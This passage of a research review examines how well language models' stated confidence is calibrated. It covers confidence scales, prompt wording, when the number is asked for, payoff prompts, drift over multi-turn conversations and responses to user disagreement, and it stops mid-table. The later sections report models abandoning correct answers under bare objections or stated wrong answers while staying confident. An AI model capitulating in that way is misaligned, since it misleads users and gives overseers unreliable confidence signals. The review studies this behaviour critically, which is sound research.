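The measure may also favor some scales over others. Dai and Wang converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and used cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95. With the lower cutoff, 95 out of 100 counts as high confidence but 9 out of 10 does not, because it only equals the cutoff. A coarse scale could therefore score worse without carrying less information. AUROC needs no cutoff, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale. Their efficiency figures are also hard to interpret because their formula for d′ uses the model's confidence, while the standard formula uses performance on the task.

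Measured calibration also improved on the 0–20 scale, but mostly because of how ECE sorts answers into bins. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With an equal number of answers in each bin, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama-4-Maverick's fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins and from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal-count bins. When most replies are 90, 95 or 100, a small change in the bin boundaries moves a large share of the answers into different bins.

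Some of the accuracies in this experiment look too low. GPT-5.2 got 78% of the GSM8K problems right, well below the much older GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. If the scoring marked some right answers wrong, the models would look more overconfident than they are. The comparison of scales might still be valid, since accuracy barely changed between them.

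Other tests give the 0–20 scale only partial support. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. ECE was 0.41 on both the 0–20 and the 0–100 scale, though they didn't measure meta-d′. In *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Llama-3-8B did better on MMLU with a 0–10 scale or with words than with a 0–100 scale. Tian and colleagues had found in 2023 that numbers worked as well as words or better, mostly with larger models. A 0–20 scale is a reasonable default because it takes no extra effort to try, but these results give little reason to expect it to fix an overconfident model.

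Models keep using round numbers even when the scale makes them awkward. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of replies were multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was 58–68%, and between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. Raising the bottom of the scale did more harm. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, efficiency fell for every model, including GPT-5.2, which dropped from 0.92 to 0.69. A reply of 90 on that scale should mean 75% confidence, but the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their replies over the new range.

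Dai and Wang suggest that models favor certain numbers because those numbers are common in training text. This is plausible and fits the high probabilities that Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B assigned to multiples of five. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the models' confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC on the ordinary 0–100 scale ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

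### The wording

Xia and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence stays the same when a prompt changes its wording but not its meaning. They used models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. For each question, they took the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the model's confidence across different versions of the prompt. The robustness score is 1 minus the average:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i$$

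A model whose confidence never changes scores 1. The worst possible score is 0.5, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

Stated confidence had a typical spread of 1.4 percentage points when the researchers varied the prompt that asked the question (a score of 0.986), and 8.7 points when they varied the prompt that asked for confidence (a score of 0.913). The wording of the confidence request therefore had about six times as much effect as the wording of the question prompt.

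The higher score is less impressive than it looks because the model was rating nearly the same text each time, so there was little reason for its confidence to change. The ten question prompts differed only in small ways, such as "answer the question" or "provide an answer", and the separate request for confidence that followed always had the same wording. Xia and colleagues also compared only versions that had led to equivalent answers. Even so, the model's confidence sometimes changed completely. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to all ten versions of a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

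The seven confidence requests differed more. Some changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage), and others replaced the key word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Two asked the model to choose from 13 phrases ranging from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and one of these gave each phrase a letter. Switching from numbers to phrases changed the pattern of confidence more than changing the scale or the key word did. Part of that difference comes from converting the phrases to numbers, since "almost certain" counts as 95% and a model that would otherwise write 100% loses five points. Larger models were more consistent, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered phrases.

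Other researchers have found that rewording makes little difference. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini several versions of a prompt that all asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, and its Brier score on PopQA stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. They also tried five versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. ECE varied by less than 0.04 between prompts in eight of nine subjects, and by 0.07 in the ninth, history. The subject mattered far more, with ECE around 0.11 in economics and 0.48 in engineering. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, its metacognitive efficiency on MMLU barely changed, going from 0.94 to 0.93.

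These results are compatible with Xia and colleagues' because the two studies measured different things. Xia and colleagues tracked the confidence in each answer, while Zong and colleagues compared averages over thousands of answers. If a new wording raises half the confidence scores by nine points and lowers the other half by nine, average calibration may hardly change. Zong and colleagues also kept the scale fixed while rewording the prompt.

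Ordinary rewording matters little when comparing models on a benchmark, but it matters more to an overseer who accepts every answer above a confidence threshold. Most stated confidences fall within a narrow range near the top of the scale, so a change of nine points can easily move an answer across the threshold. The overseer should choose the threshold for a specific wording and recheck it if the wording changes.

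### When the model gives the number

A program can request confidence in the same call as the answer or in a second call afterward. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on factual questions about subjects such as awards, rivers and political offices. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on questions with exactly one right answer. The model answered 48% of these correctly.

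| How the model gave its confidence | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number along with the answer | 94.8% | 0.584 |
| Several possible answers, each with a number | 81.9% | 0.607 |
| A number in a second call | 63.6% | 0.665 |
| P(True) in a second call | 79.2% | 0.729 |

The second call reduced overconfidence from 47 points to 16. It also improved AUROC, which lowering every number by the same amount would not have done. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones even better, but its average confidence was further from the model's accuracy.

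It isn't clear why the second call helped. The model may be able to check the answer like any other claim because the whole answer is in its context. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites research in which a model computed its confidence automatically while writing the answer, stored it near the answer and retrieved it when asked for a number. If Llama-3.1-70B works the same way, the same signal may be available with or without a second call, and the timing may change only how the model turns that signal into a number. A second call can also change who appears to have written the answer, which itself affects confidence.

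Tian and colleagues got the opposite result with ChatGPT, whose ECE on trivia nearly doubled when they asked for its probability in a separate turn. ChatGPT was already well calibrated on those questions when it gave the number with its answer, so it had little room to improve, far less than Llama-3.1-70B. Asking separately is worth testing on any badly overconfident model, but it isn't a safe general rule.

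Asking for several possible answers, each with its own confidence, makes the model consider alternatives. This format lowered Llama-3.1-70B's average confidence by 13 points, but it can fail badly when more than one answer is right. On questions with six right answers, the model's accuracy rose to 61.7%, yet its average confidence fell to 56.9% in this format, while it stayed at 92.3% when the model gave a single answer and number. The model had probably divided its confidence among the candidates as if only one could be right. On a mix of questions with one, two, four and six right answers, this format had an AUROC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing.

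Rating every option therefore makes most sense when only one can be correct, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Collecting all the ratings in one reply then helps, because a program can check that they add up to 100%. The separate ratings in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment added up to far more than 100%.

### Required data structures

Many programs require the reply in JSON, a text format that stores each value under a named field. None of these experiments isolates the effect of that requirement. An easy direct test would keep the question, scale, wording and timing the same and change only whether the reply must be in JSON.

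The order of the fields in a confidence form may affect the number. A language model writes its reply in order, so if the confidence field comes before the answer field, the model states its confidence before it has written an answer. It could then be predicting whether it will answer correctly instead of judging an answer it has already given. This would matter less for a reasoning model, which may have settled on its answer before it starts to fill in the fields.

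A numeric field also limits what the model can express. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt didn't require a whole number. Their final prompt required one whole number and left no room for caveats. This makes replies easier for a program to read, but it loses the difference between an answer of "90" and one of "somewhere between 70 and 95". It is an open question whether the resulting numbers are better or worse calibrated.

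### Stating the payoff

A prompt can also tell the model how many points each outcome is worth. Zong and colleagues' method, I-CALM, combines these payoffs with a request for confidence and five general principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, the model gains 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and loses 1 for a wrong answer. The points exist only in the prompt, and the method involves no training. If the model writes "I don't know", it must still give its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so the researchers can check whether the withheld answer was right.

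These payoffs imply a threshold. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points from answering, which is more than 0.4 only if $p$ is above 0.7. In general, with a gain of $\alpha$ for a right answer, a loss of $\beta$ for a wrong one and a gain of $\gamma$ for withholding, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the PopQA questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Simply permitting a model to write "I don't know" had much less predictable effects. With that permission, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%.

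I-CALM also changed the confidence the models stated, compared with a prompt that asked for confidence and allowed "I don't know" but included no payoffs or principles. ECE over all questions, including the best guesses, fell from 0.172 to 0.104 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.389 to 0.332 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.533 to 0.446 for Llama-3-8B. For GPT-5 mini, the payoffs mattered more than the principles. Removing the payoffs from the full prompt raised ECE from 0.10 to 0.17, and removing the principles raised it to 0.12.

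The "I don't know" step may explain much of this improvement. After writing those words, GPT-5 mini often gave its best guess a confidence between 0.1 and 0.4, a range that models rarely use in ordinary forms. The payoffs made the model write "I don't know" more often, and a low number is natural after those words.

The request for confidence also affected how often GPT-5 mini answered. When Zong and colleagues removed that request but kept the payoffs and principles, the model answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and it withheld many more answers that would have been right.

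An overseer could instead ask for confidence without any payoffs and reject answers below a confidence threshold. Zong and colleagues compared this with I-CALM when both methods accepted the same number of answers. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. The threshold did slightly better for GPT-5 mini (0.48 against 0.44), but I-CALM did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and much better for Llama-3-8B (0.49 against 0.28). Most of the paper's headline average improvement of 28.7% comes from Llama-3-8B.

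Models don't seem to calculate the best response to the payoffs. When the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the confidence needed to justify answering rose from 70% to above 99%, but GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, the best policy was never to answer. The model became more cautious, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The payoffs seem to be only a rough guide to how cautious to be, so anyone who needs a particular error rate has to find suitable values by trial and error.

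## Does confidence drift as a conversation goes on?

Ideally, a model's confidence would change when a conversation adds useful information, but not when it only adds text, such as the model's own earlier replies. In experiments where nobody challenges the model, confidence often doesn't behave this way, at least in the open models from 2024 that most of these experiments used. But stated confidence shows little sign of a general drift as a conversation goes on. It rises in some models, falls in others and often stays about the same.

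### Guessing games with accumulating hints

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, ran the most thorough experiment, using guessing games. On each turn, one language model gave a hint about a secret object or city, and a second model guessed the answer and reported whether any other answer still fit. The game ended when the guess was right and the second model reported that no other answer fit. The researchers discarded games that never reached this point, which left games about 226 objects and 223 cities.

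The researchers then replayed the recorded games to Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B). After every hint, they measured the model's confidence in its best guess. In one game, the first four hints reveal that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor, in Indonesia, but many other cities fit those hints.

The researchers also used two existing sets of quiz questions, GRACE and TrickMe, in which the clues run from obscure to easy. A quiz question has only one possible answer from the start, and the player's difficulty is knowing it. In the guessing games, early hints fit many answers, so even a player who knew every city in the world could not be sure which was correct.

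To compare games of different lengths, the researchers measured how far along each turn was. Turn 3 of 6 and turn 5 of 10 both count as halfway. They sorted the answers into $B$ groups by this fraction and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

InfoECE groups answers by how much information the model has received, rather than by confidence as ordinary ECE does, so overconfidence in some guesses can cancel underconfidence in others at the same stage of the game.

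The other measure, Kendall's τ, shows whether confidence rises during a game. It compares every pair of turns and equals the share of pairs in which confidence is higher on the later turn minus the share in which it is lower. If a model's confidence over five turns is 60, 70, 70, 65 and 90, it rises in seven of the ten pairs, falls in two and ties in one, so τ is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues want τ to be close to 1, but this is a little too strict, because a sensible player becomes less sure if the first hints point strongly to Cairo and the next one rules it out.

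### Asking whether the clues settle the answer

Zhang and colleagues also proposed P(Sufficient), a measure like P(True) except that the model judges whether the clues are enough to establish that its guess is the only correct answer, rather than whether the guess is true. If a player guesses Bogor after four hints and is right by luck, P(Sufficient) should still be low because the hints don't rule out other cities.

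This makes P(Sufficient) an odd estimate of whether an answer is right. If five cities fit the hints equally well, a guess has a 20% chance of being right, but the chance that the hints determine the answer is zero. A perfect P(Sufficient) would therefore be underconfident for most of the game. P(Sufficient) still did better than the alternatives in these games because they were so overconfident.

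| InfoECE | Llama 3.1 8B, objects | Llama 3.1 8B, cities | Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | Qwen2.5 72B, objects | Qwen2.5 72B, cities | Qwen2.5 72B, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Sampled confidence | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
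| *Average accuracy* | *25%* | *15%* | *36%* | *32%* | *16%* | *47%* |

Stated confidence was far too high. In the city games, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence averaged about 87%, but its answers were right 15% of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step before giving the number didn't reliably help. Two results for that prompt look like errors. One is an InfoECE of 0.96 for Llama 3.1 70B on GRACE, where its accuracy averaged 48%. A gap that large would require confidence to be almost the exact opposite of accuracy, but confidence rose with the clues.

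Sampled confidence worked well for Llama 3.1 8B on the quiz questions but had the highest error of the four measures for Qwen2.5 72B in the city games. A likely reason is that the model names the same well-known city in nearly every sample, even though the hints fit many other places. Sampled confidence also tracked the hints poorly in those games, with a τ of 0.13 for Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence, 0.55 for P(True) and 0.84 for P(Sufficient).

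P(Sufficient) had the lowest error in the city games for all four models. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an InfoECE of 0.05 for cities and 0.13 for objects. But accuracy in the city games was 13% to 19%, so any measure that gives low numbers will look fairly well calibrated there. On the quiz questions, where accuracy was higher, P(Sufficient) was no better than P(True) for Qwen2.5 72B and clearly worse than sampled confidence for Llama 3.1 8B.

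When the researchers measured confidence in the correct answer instead of the model's current guess, confidence tracked the hints more closely under every method, and P(Sufficient) reached a τ of 0.94 for Qwen2.5 72B in the city games. The models seemed partly able to detect that the hints were converging on the right city, even when they would have guessed another one. An overseer can't use this measurement directly because it requires knowing the answer.

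A later paper, *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), trains models to follow the evidence in a similar way. The model first chooses whether to answer or ask for more information, and its confidence is the probability it gives to answering. The training improved calibration on medical diagnosis and on questions that require combining several facts, in three Qwen models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and in Kimi K2.6. This suggests that training can correct at least part of the problem.

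People handle accumulating clues better than the models they have been compared with. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), the source of one of the quiz sets, reports live competitions between human trivia teams and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. A team could interrupt the clues when it was sure enough to answer. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to interrupt when they had the right answer, while the models became less likely to. The models were also more confident than people in wrong answers, partly because of how the questions were written. The question writers could see an older model's guesses as they wrote, and were encouraged to include clues that led it to a confident mistake.

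### Hints that contain no information

Confidence might rise during a game because the hints are useful or simply because the conversation is longer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with one that gave no information. In the city games, the replacement might be that the city has people living in it or contains buildings. In the object games, one replacement was the question "Is it what it is?", answered yes. An ideal player's confidence would not change after such a hint.

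The table gives the average change across the four models, in percentage points.

| Change in confidence | Objects, empty hint | Objects, real hint | Cities, empty hint | Cities, real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −1.9 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Sampled confidence | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 | +0.5 | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 | +12.5 | −10.7 | +3.6 |

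P(True) had the clearest problem in the city games, where it rose for two models even after an empty hint. For Qwen2.5 72B, it rose from 52% to 67%, about half its rise after a real hint. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 12 points after an empty hint and by only 10 after a real one. But a longer conversation doesn't always raise P(True). It didn't change for Llama 3.1 70B, fell slightly for Qwen2.5 7B, and fell on average in the object games.

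The form of the hints may explain why the two games differed. In the city games, real hints answer open questions ("What continent is the city in?"), while every empty hint is a "Yes" to a yes-or-no question. A model might treat that "Yes" as a sign that it is on the right track. In the object games, real hints also answer yes-or-no questions, so an empty one stands out less. Using empty hints that answer open questions would test this explanation.

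P(Sufficient) usually fell after an empty hint, and the researchers treat this as a strength of the measure. That seems wrong, because the earlier clues are still as informative as before. Qwen2.5 7B's drop from 41% to 20% in the city games is as unjustified as the rise in P(True). For Qwen2.5 72B in the same games, a real hint lowered P(Sufficient) by 13 points and an empty one by 12, so the measure barely distinguished between them. Some of these changes may also come from the model switching to a different guess after the new hint.

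Stated confidence passed the empty-hint test on average, but it also barely changed after real hints. Individual models varied more, with a real hint about a city raising stated confidence by 13 points in Llama 3.1 70B and lowering it by 9 in Qwen2.5 7B. So an overseer who sees a model's stated confidence rise during a conversation can't assume that the model has learned something useful.

### The same clues as a dialogue or a summary

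Zhang and colleagues also made the closest like-for-like comparison between a conversation and a single question. They put a short summary of the hints up to a given turn in one prompt, so the model had the same facts without the back-and-forth. Accuracy differed by less than a point on average, but confidence often changed a great deal.

| Average confidence | Dialogue | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, cities, stated confidence | 87% | 73% |
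| Llama 3.1 70B, cities, stated confidence | 81% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cities, P(True) | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, objects, sampled confidence | 43% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, objects, P(Sufficient) | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, objects, P(Sufficient) | 63% | 13% |

The summary made the smaller Llama model less overconfident and the larger one more overconfident, although both models' confidence remained far above their accuracy, which was less than 20%. A rule such as "subtract ten points in a conversation" would therefore help with one model and hurt with the other. Sampled confidence was more stable, probably because it depends on the answers, and the format hardly affected how often the answers were right.

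It isn't clear which feature of the dialogue affects the model's confidence. The summary is shorter, worded differently, and changes the model's apparent role. In the recorded games, the questions appear as the assistant's messages, so the model seems to have chosen them, while in the summary it receives a list of facts. The researchers report no AUROC for the comparison, so it's unknown whether the format changed only the level of confidence or also how well confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones.

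The paper's appendix concludes that small models are well calibrated on P(Sufficient) only with the dialogue, while large ones do better with the summary. This conclusion is doubtful because the two Llama models seem to be swapped in the appendix. It lists an InfoECE of 0.07 for the 8B model and 0.40 for the 70B model on the object dialogues, whereas the main results list 0.41 and 0.13. The averages in the table above also suggest that the summary worsened the 70B model's calibration, since its P(Sufficient) fell to 15% while its accuracy stayed near 32%.

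Models aren't equally accurate in the two formats on every task. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found that models diagnosed psychiatric cases less accurately when the information arrived in stages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that 17 models did worse on medical questions when the possible answers came one at a time. On tasks like these, a model that was equally confident in both formats would be more overconfident in the conversation.

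### Rereading its own answers

Much of the text in most conversations is the model's own writing, rather than hints as in the guessing games, and a model might become more confident by seeing its earlier answer again. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, then got a second chance to answer. In one condition it could see its first choice, and in another the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". The second prompt also mentioned advice from another model, but the researchers blanked out that advice in the relevant conditions.

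Since the second turn contained no new information, confidence in the first choice should have stayed the same. It stayed within 0.1 percentage points when that choice was hidden, but was 21 points too high when the choice was visible, and in that case the model never switched to the other option. The researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, after adjusting them to match the model's accuracy.

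The model wasn't just copying. In a separate test with a very easy question (which of two numbers is even), the researchers showed the model a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw the answer it had really given. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their answers when they could see them. The result fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers labeled as their own. But it shows a jump when the answer becomes visible, not a drift that continues over many turns.

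Even a polite follow-up can move different confidence measures in opposite directions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, then asked it to answer again and change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Stated confidence fell by 10 points, token-probability confidence rose by 14, and P(True) moved by less than one. The changes were almost the same when the user said the answer was correct. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points in each case.

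Tran attributes the fall in stated confidence to the number of turns, but his results suggest that the wording of the follow-up matters more. When the follow-up was just "Again, briefly", stated confidence fell by only 1 point. The longer message mentions the possibility of being wrong, which could make a model more cautious. The fall also didn't appear in other models. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after both kinds of follow-up, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose slightly when the user agreed. The rise in token-probability confidence did appear in three of the four other models Tran checked, but it may just mean that text is easier to predict the second time.

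### Newer models over five turns

Only one of these drift experiments used commercial models from 2026, and it is much weaker. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 a question, then made four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain the reasoning. For comparison, he asked each question in five new chats. He wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the conversations: five factual, five technical and five open-ended.

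From the first turn to the fifth, average confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three models. Nearly all of Claude's drop came from the five open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points. It may be reasonable to become less sure of an interpretation while explaining it. Confidence on the factual questions didn't change for any model, but it was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

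The paper's stronger claim is that conversation prevents calibration from improving. It rests on these ECE values:

| ECE | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, new chats | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
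| Gemini 3.1 Pro, new chats | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, new chats | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

A model in a new chat has no memory of the previous one, so the second chat is the same experiment as the first. Something about the measurement or the scoring must have been different the first time, because Gemini's reported ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between them. Seeing the question again can't explain the drop, although Harshavardhan describes it as a natural improvement from doing so.

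The open-ended questions are the likely cause. They have no single correct answer, and Claude's answers to them got accuracy scores near zero. If a model is almost certain of all 15 answers and the scoring marks only the five open-ended ones wrong, its ECE is about 5/15, or 0.333, which is close to every first-turn value in the conversations. The ECE of all three models is also high on the first, third and fifth turns and low on the second and fourth. Three models from different companies are unlikely to share this pattern by chance, and a quirk in the scoring would easily explain it.

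It is also unclear how the study measured drift. The paper measures confidence from the models' replies to a question about what they were most and least confident in, but that question appears only once per conversation, at a random point. Measuring a change between the first and fifth turns requires two readings. The study is therefore weak evidence for drift, and its sample is too small to rule it out.

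A conversation can also change what a model believes, which makes changes in its confidence harder to interpret. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. When the answer changes, the new confidence refers to a different claim, so a study of drift has to record both the answer and the confidence.

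### Comparing all the formats

No published experiment appears to have tested the same questions as single questions, in a conversation and in an agentic task. Zhang and colleagues compared the first two. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) studies how different kinds of tools affect agents' calibration, but doesn't include conversations. One difficulty with comparing all three is that an agent with a search tool will often find answers that the same model couldn't have given from memory, so its confidence ought to differ.

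Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the answer the same, as Kim and Kang did when they varied the wording of a prompt. For example, researchers could show a model the same answer after a bare question, after ten turns of chat and after a log of searches that found nothing relevant, each time using the same words to ask how confident it is in the answer. Any consistent difference in confidence would come from the format, because the answer and the useful evidence would be the same in all three cases.

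## What happens to confidence when the user disagrees?

A user can often get a model to abandon a correct answer by disagreeing with it, and by some measures the model is then highly confident in its new, wrong answer. Disagreement seldom corrects a wrong answer unless the user also supplies the right one. Most experiments that measured confidence used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, while tests of newer commercial models mostly counted how often the model changed its answer.

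### One persuasive message

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the guessing games) measured how a single persuasive message affects calibration. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 2,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine). They then replied with one of eight messages, chosen at random, ranging from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." Only one of the eight proposed a different answer.

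After the message, the expected calibration error of token-probability confidence rose from 0.064 to 0.264 on trivia, from 0.073 to 0.216 on science and from 0.241 to 0.350 on search questions. The model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and its confidence didn't fall to match. On average, the model had gone from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. An overseer therefore can't take a rise in confidence as reassurance. The rise isn't by itself a warning sign either, because the model may lose right answers just as often when its confidence falls.

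The researchers then compared several confidence measures on three models, with 1,000 test questions from each set. The table gives the ECE before and after the message.

| | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.151 → 0.321 | 0.417 → 0.511 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sampled | 0.198 → 0.281 | 0.330 → 0.301 | 0.209 → 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | 0.229 → 0.325 | 0.182 → 0.224 | 0.328 → 0.435 |
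| Qwen2.5 7B, stated | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.202 → 0.355 | 0.339 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sampled | 0.150 → 0.255 | 0.214 → 0.242 | 0.250 → 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, P(True) | 0.314 → 0.383 | 0.179 → 0.220 | 0.405 → 0.563 |
| Gemma 2 9B, stated | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.150 → 0.198 | 0.481 → 0.474 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sampled | 0.307 → 0.362 | 0.443 → 0.474 | 0.204 → 0.217 |
| Gemma 2 9B, P(True) | 0.257 → 0.274 | 0.147 → 0.194 | 0.444 → 0.436 |

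Calibration got worse in all but three of these 27 comparisons. On average, ECE rose by about 11 points for stated confidence, 6 for P(True) and less than 4 for sampled confidence. Gemma 2 9B was much less affected than the other two models, and the ECE of its stated confidence rose by only 3 points on average. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate calibrator, MTCal, that kept ECE below 0.10.

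The set-up may exaggerate the damage, because the prompt limited every reply to a phrase of one to four words. The model couldn't defend its answer, explain it or add a caveat, as it could in an ordinary chat.

### Objecting and supplying an answer

A message such as "I think that's wrong, it was Paris" both objects and supplies an answer. Tran separated the two by giving Qwen2.5-7B the same 200 trivia questions each time and changing only the user's next message. The model got 119 of the questions right and 81 wrong.

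| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, supplies no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Supplies the right answer, no objection | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and supplies the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Supplies a wrong answer, no objection | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and supplies a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

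The supplied answer did nearly all the work of correcting errors. Taking away the objection made little difference, whereas taking away the answer cut the number of corrections from 65 to 12. (Most of the right answers "lost" when the user supplied the right answer were scoring artifacts, where the model swapped one acceptable form for another.)

A bare objection, with no alternative answer supplied, made Qwen2.5-7B abandon 60% of its right answers, almost as many as a plainly stated wrong answer did. Tran's summary that answers almost never change without a supplied answer is therefore too strong. But bare objections almost never lead to an error being corrected. They seem to prompt the model to say something else without helping it choose what.

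Other models show the same imbalance. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback but corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong ones. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-5-mini. In one scenario, the model adopted the right answer whenever that answer appeared in the chat. In another, it readily dropped its wrong answers, but its replacement answers were no better than chance.

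A wrong answer was more persuasive without the objection (77 right answers lost) than with it (30). This pattern may not depend on Tran's wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that simply stating a wrong answer swayed them 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. A user can mislead a model without being rude or claiming expertise, and might be more likely to succeed that way.

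Models differ, though, in how easily a user can mislead them. On the same kind of trivia questions, Phi-4 corrected 50 errors when the user supplied the right answer and lost only 8 right answers when the user objected and supplied a wrong one. Llama-3-8B corrected 48 errors and lost 56 right answers. Phi-4 could apparently recognize many right answers that it hadn't produced itself, which is a much better reason to change an answer than the user's objection.

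### Four signals from the same conversation

Tran also recorded four confidence signals in each conversation with Qwen2.5-7B: stated confidence, token-probability confidence, P(True) and the output of a probe. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Tran trained it to predict whether the model's first answer was right, then left it unchanged for the second turn. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

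| The user's next message | Stated | Token-probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
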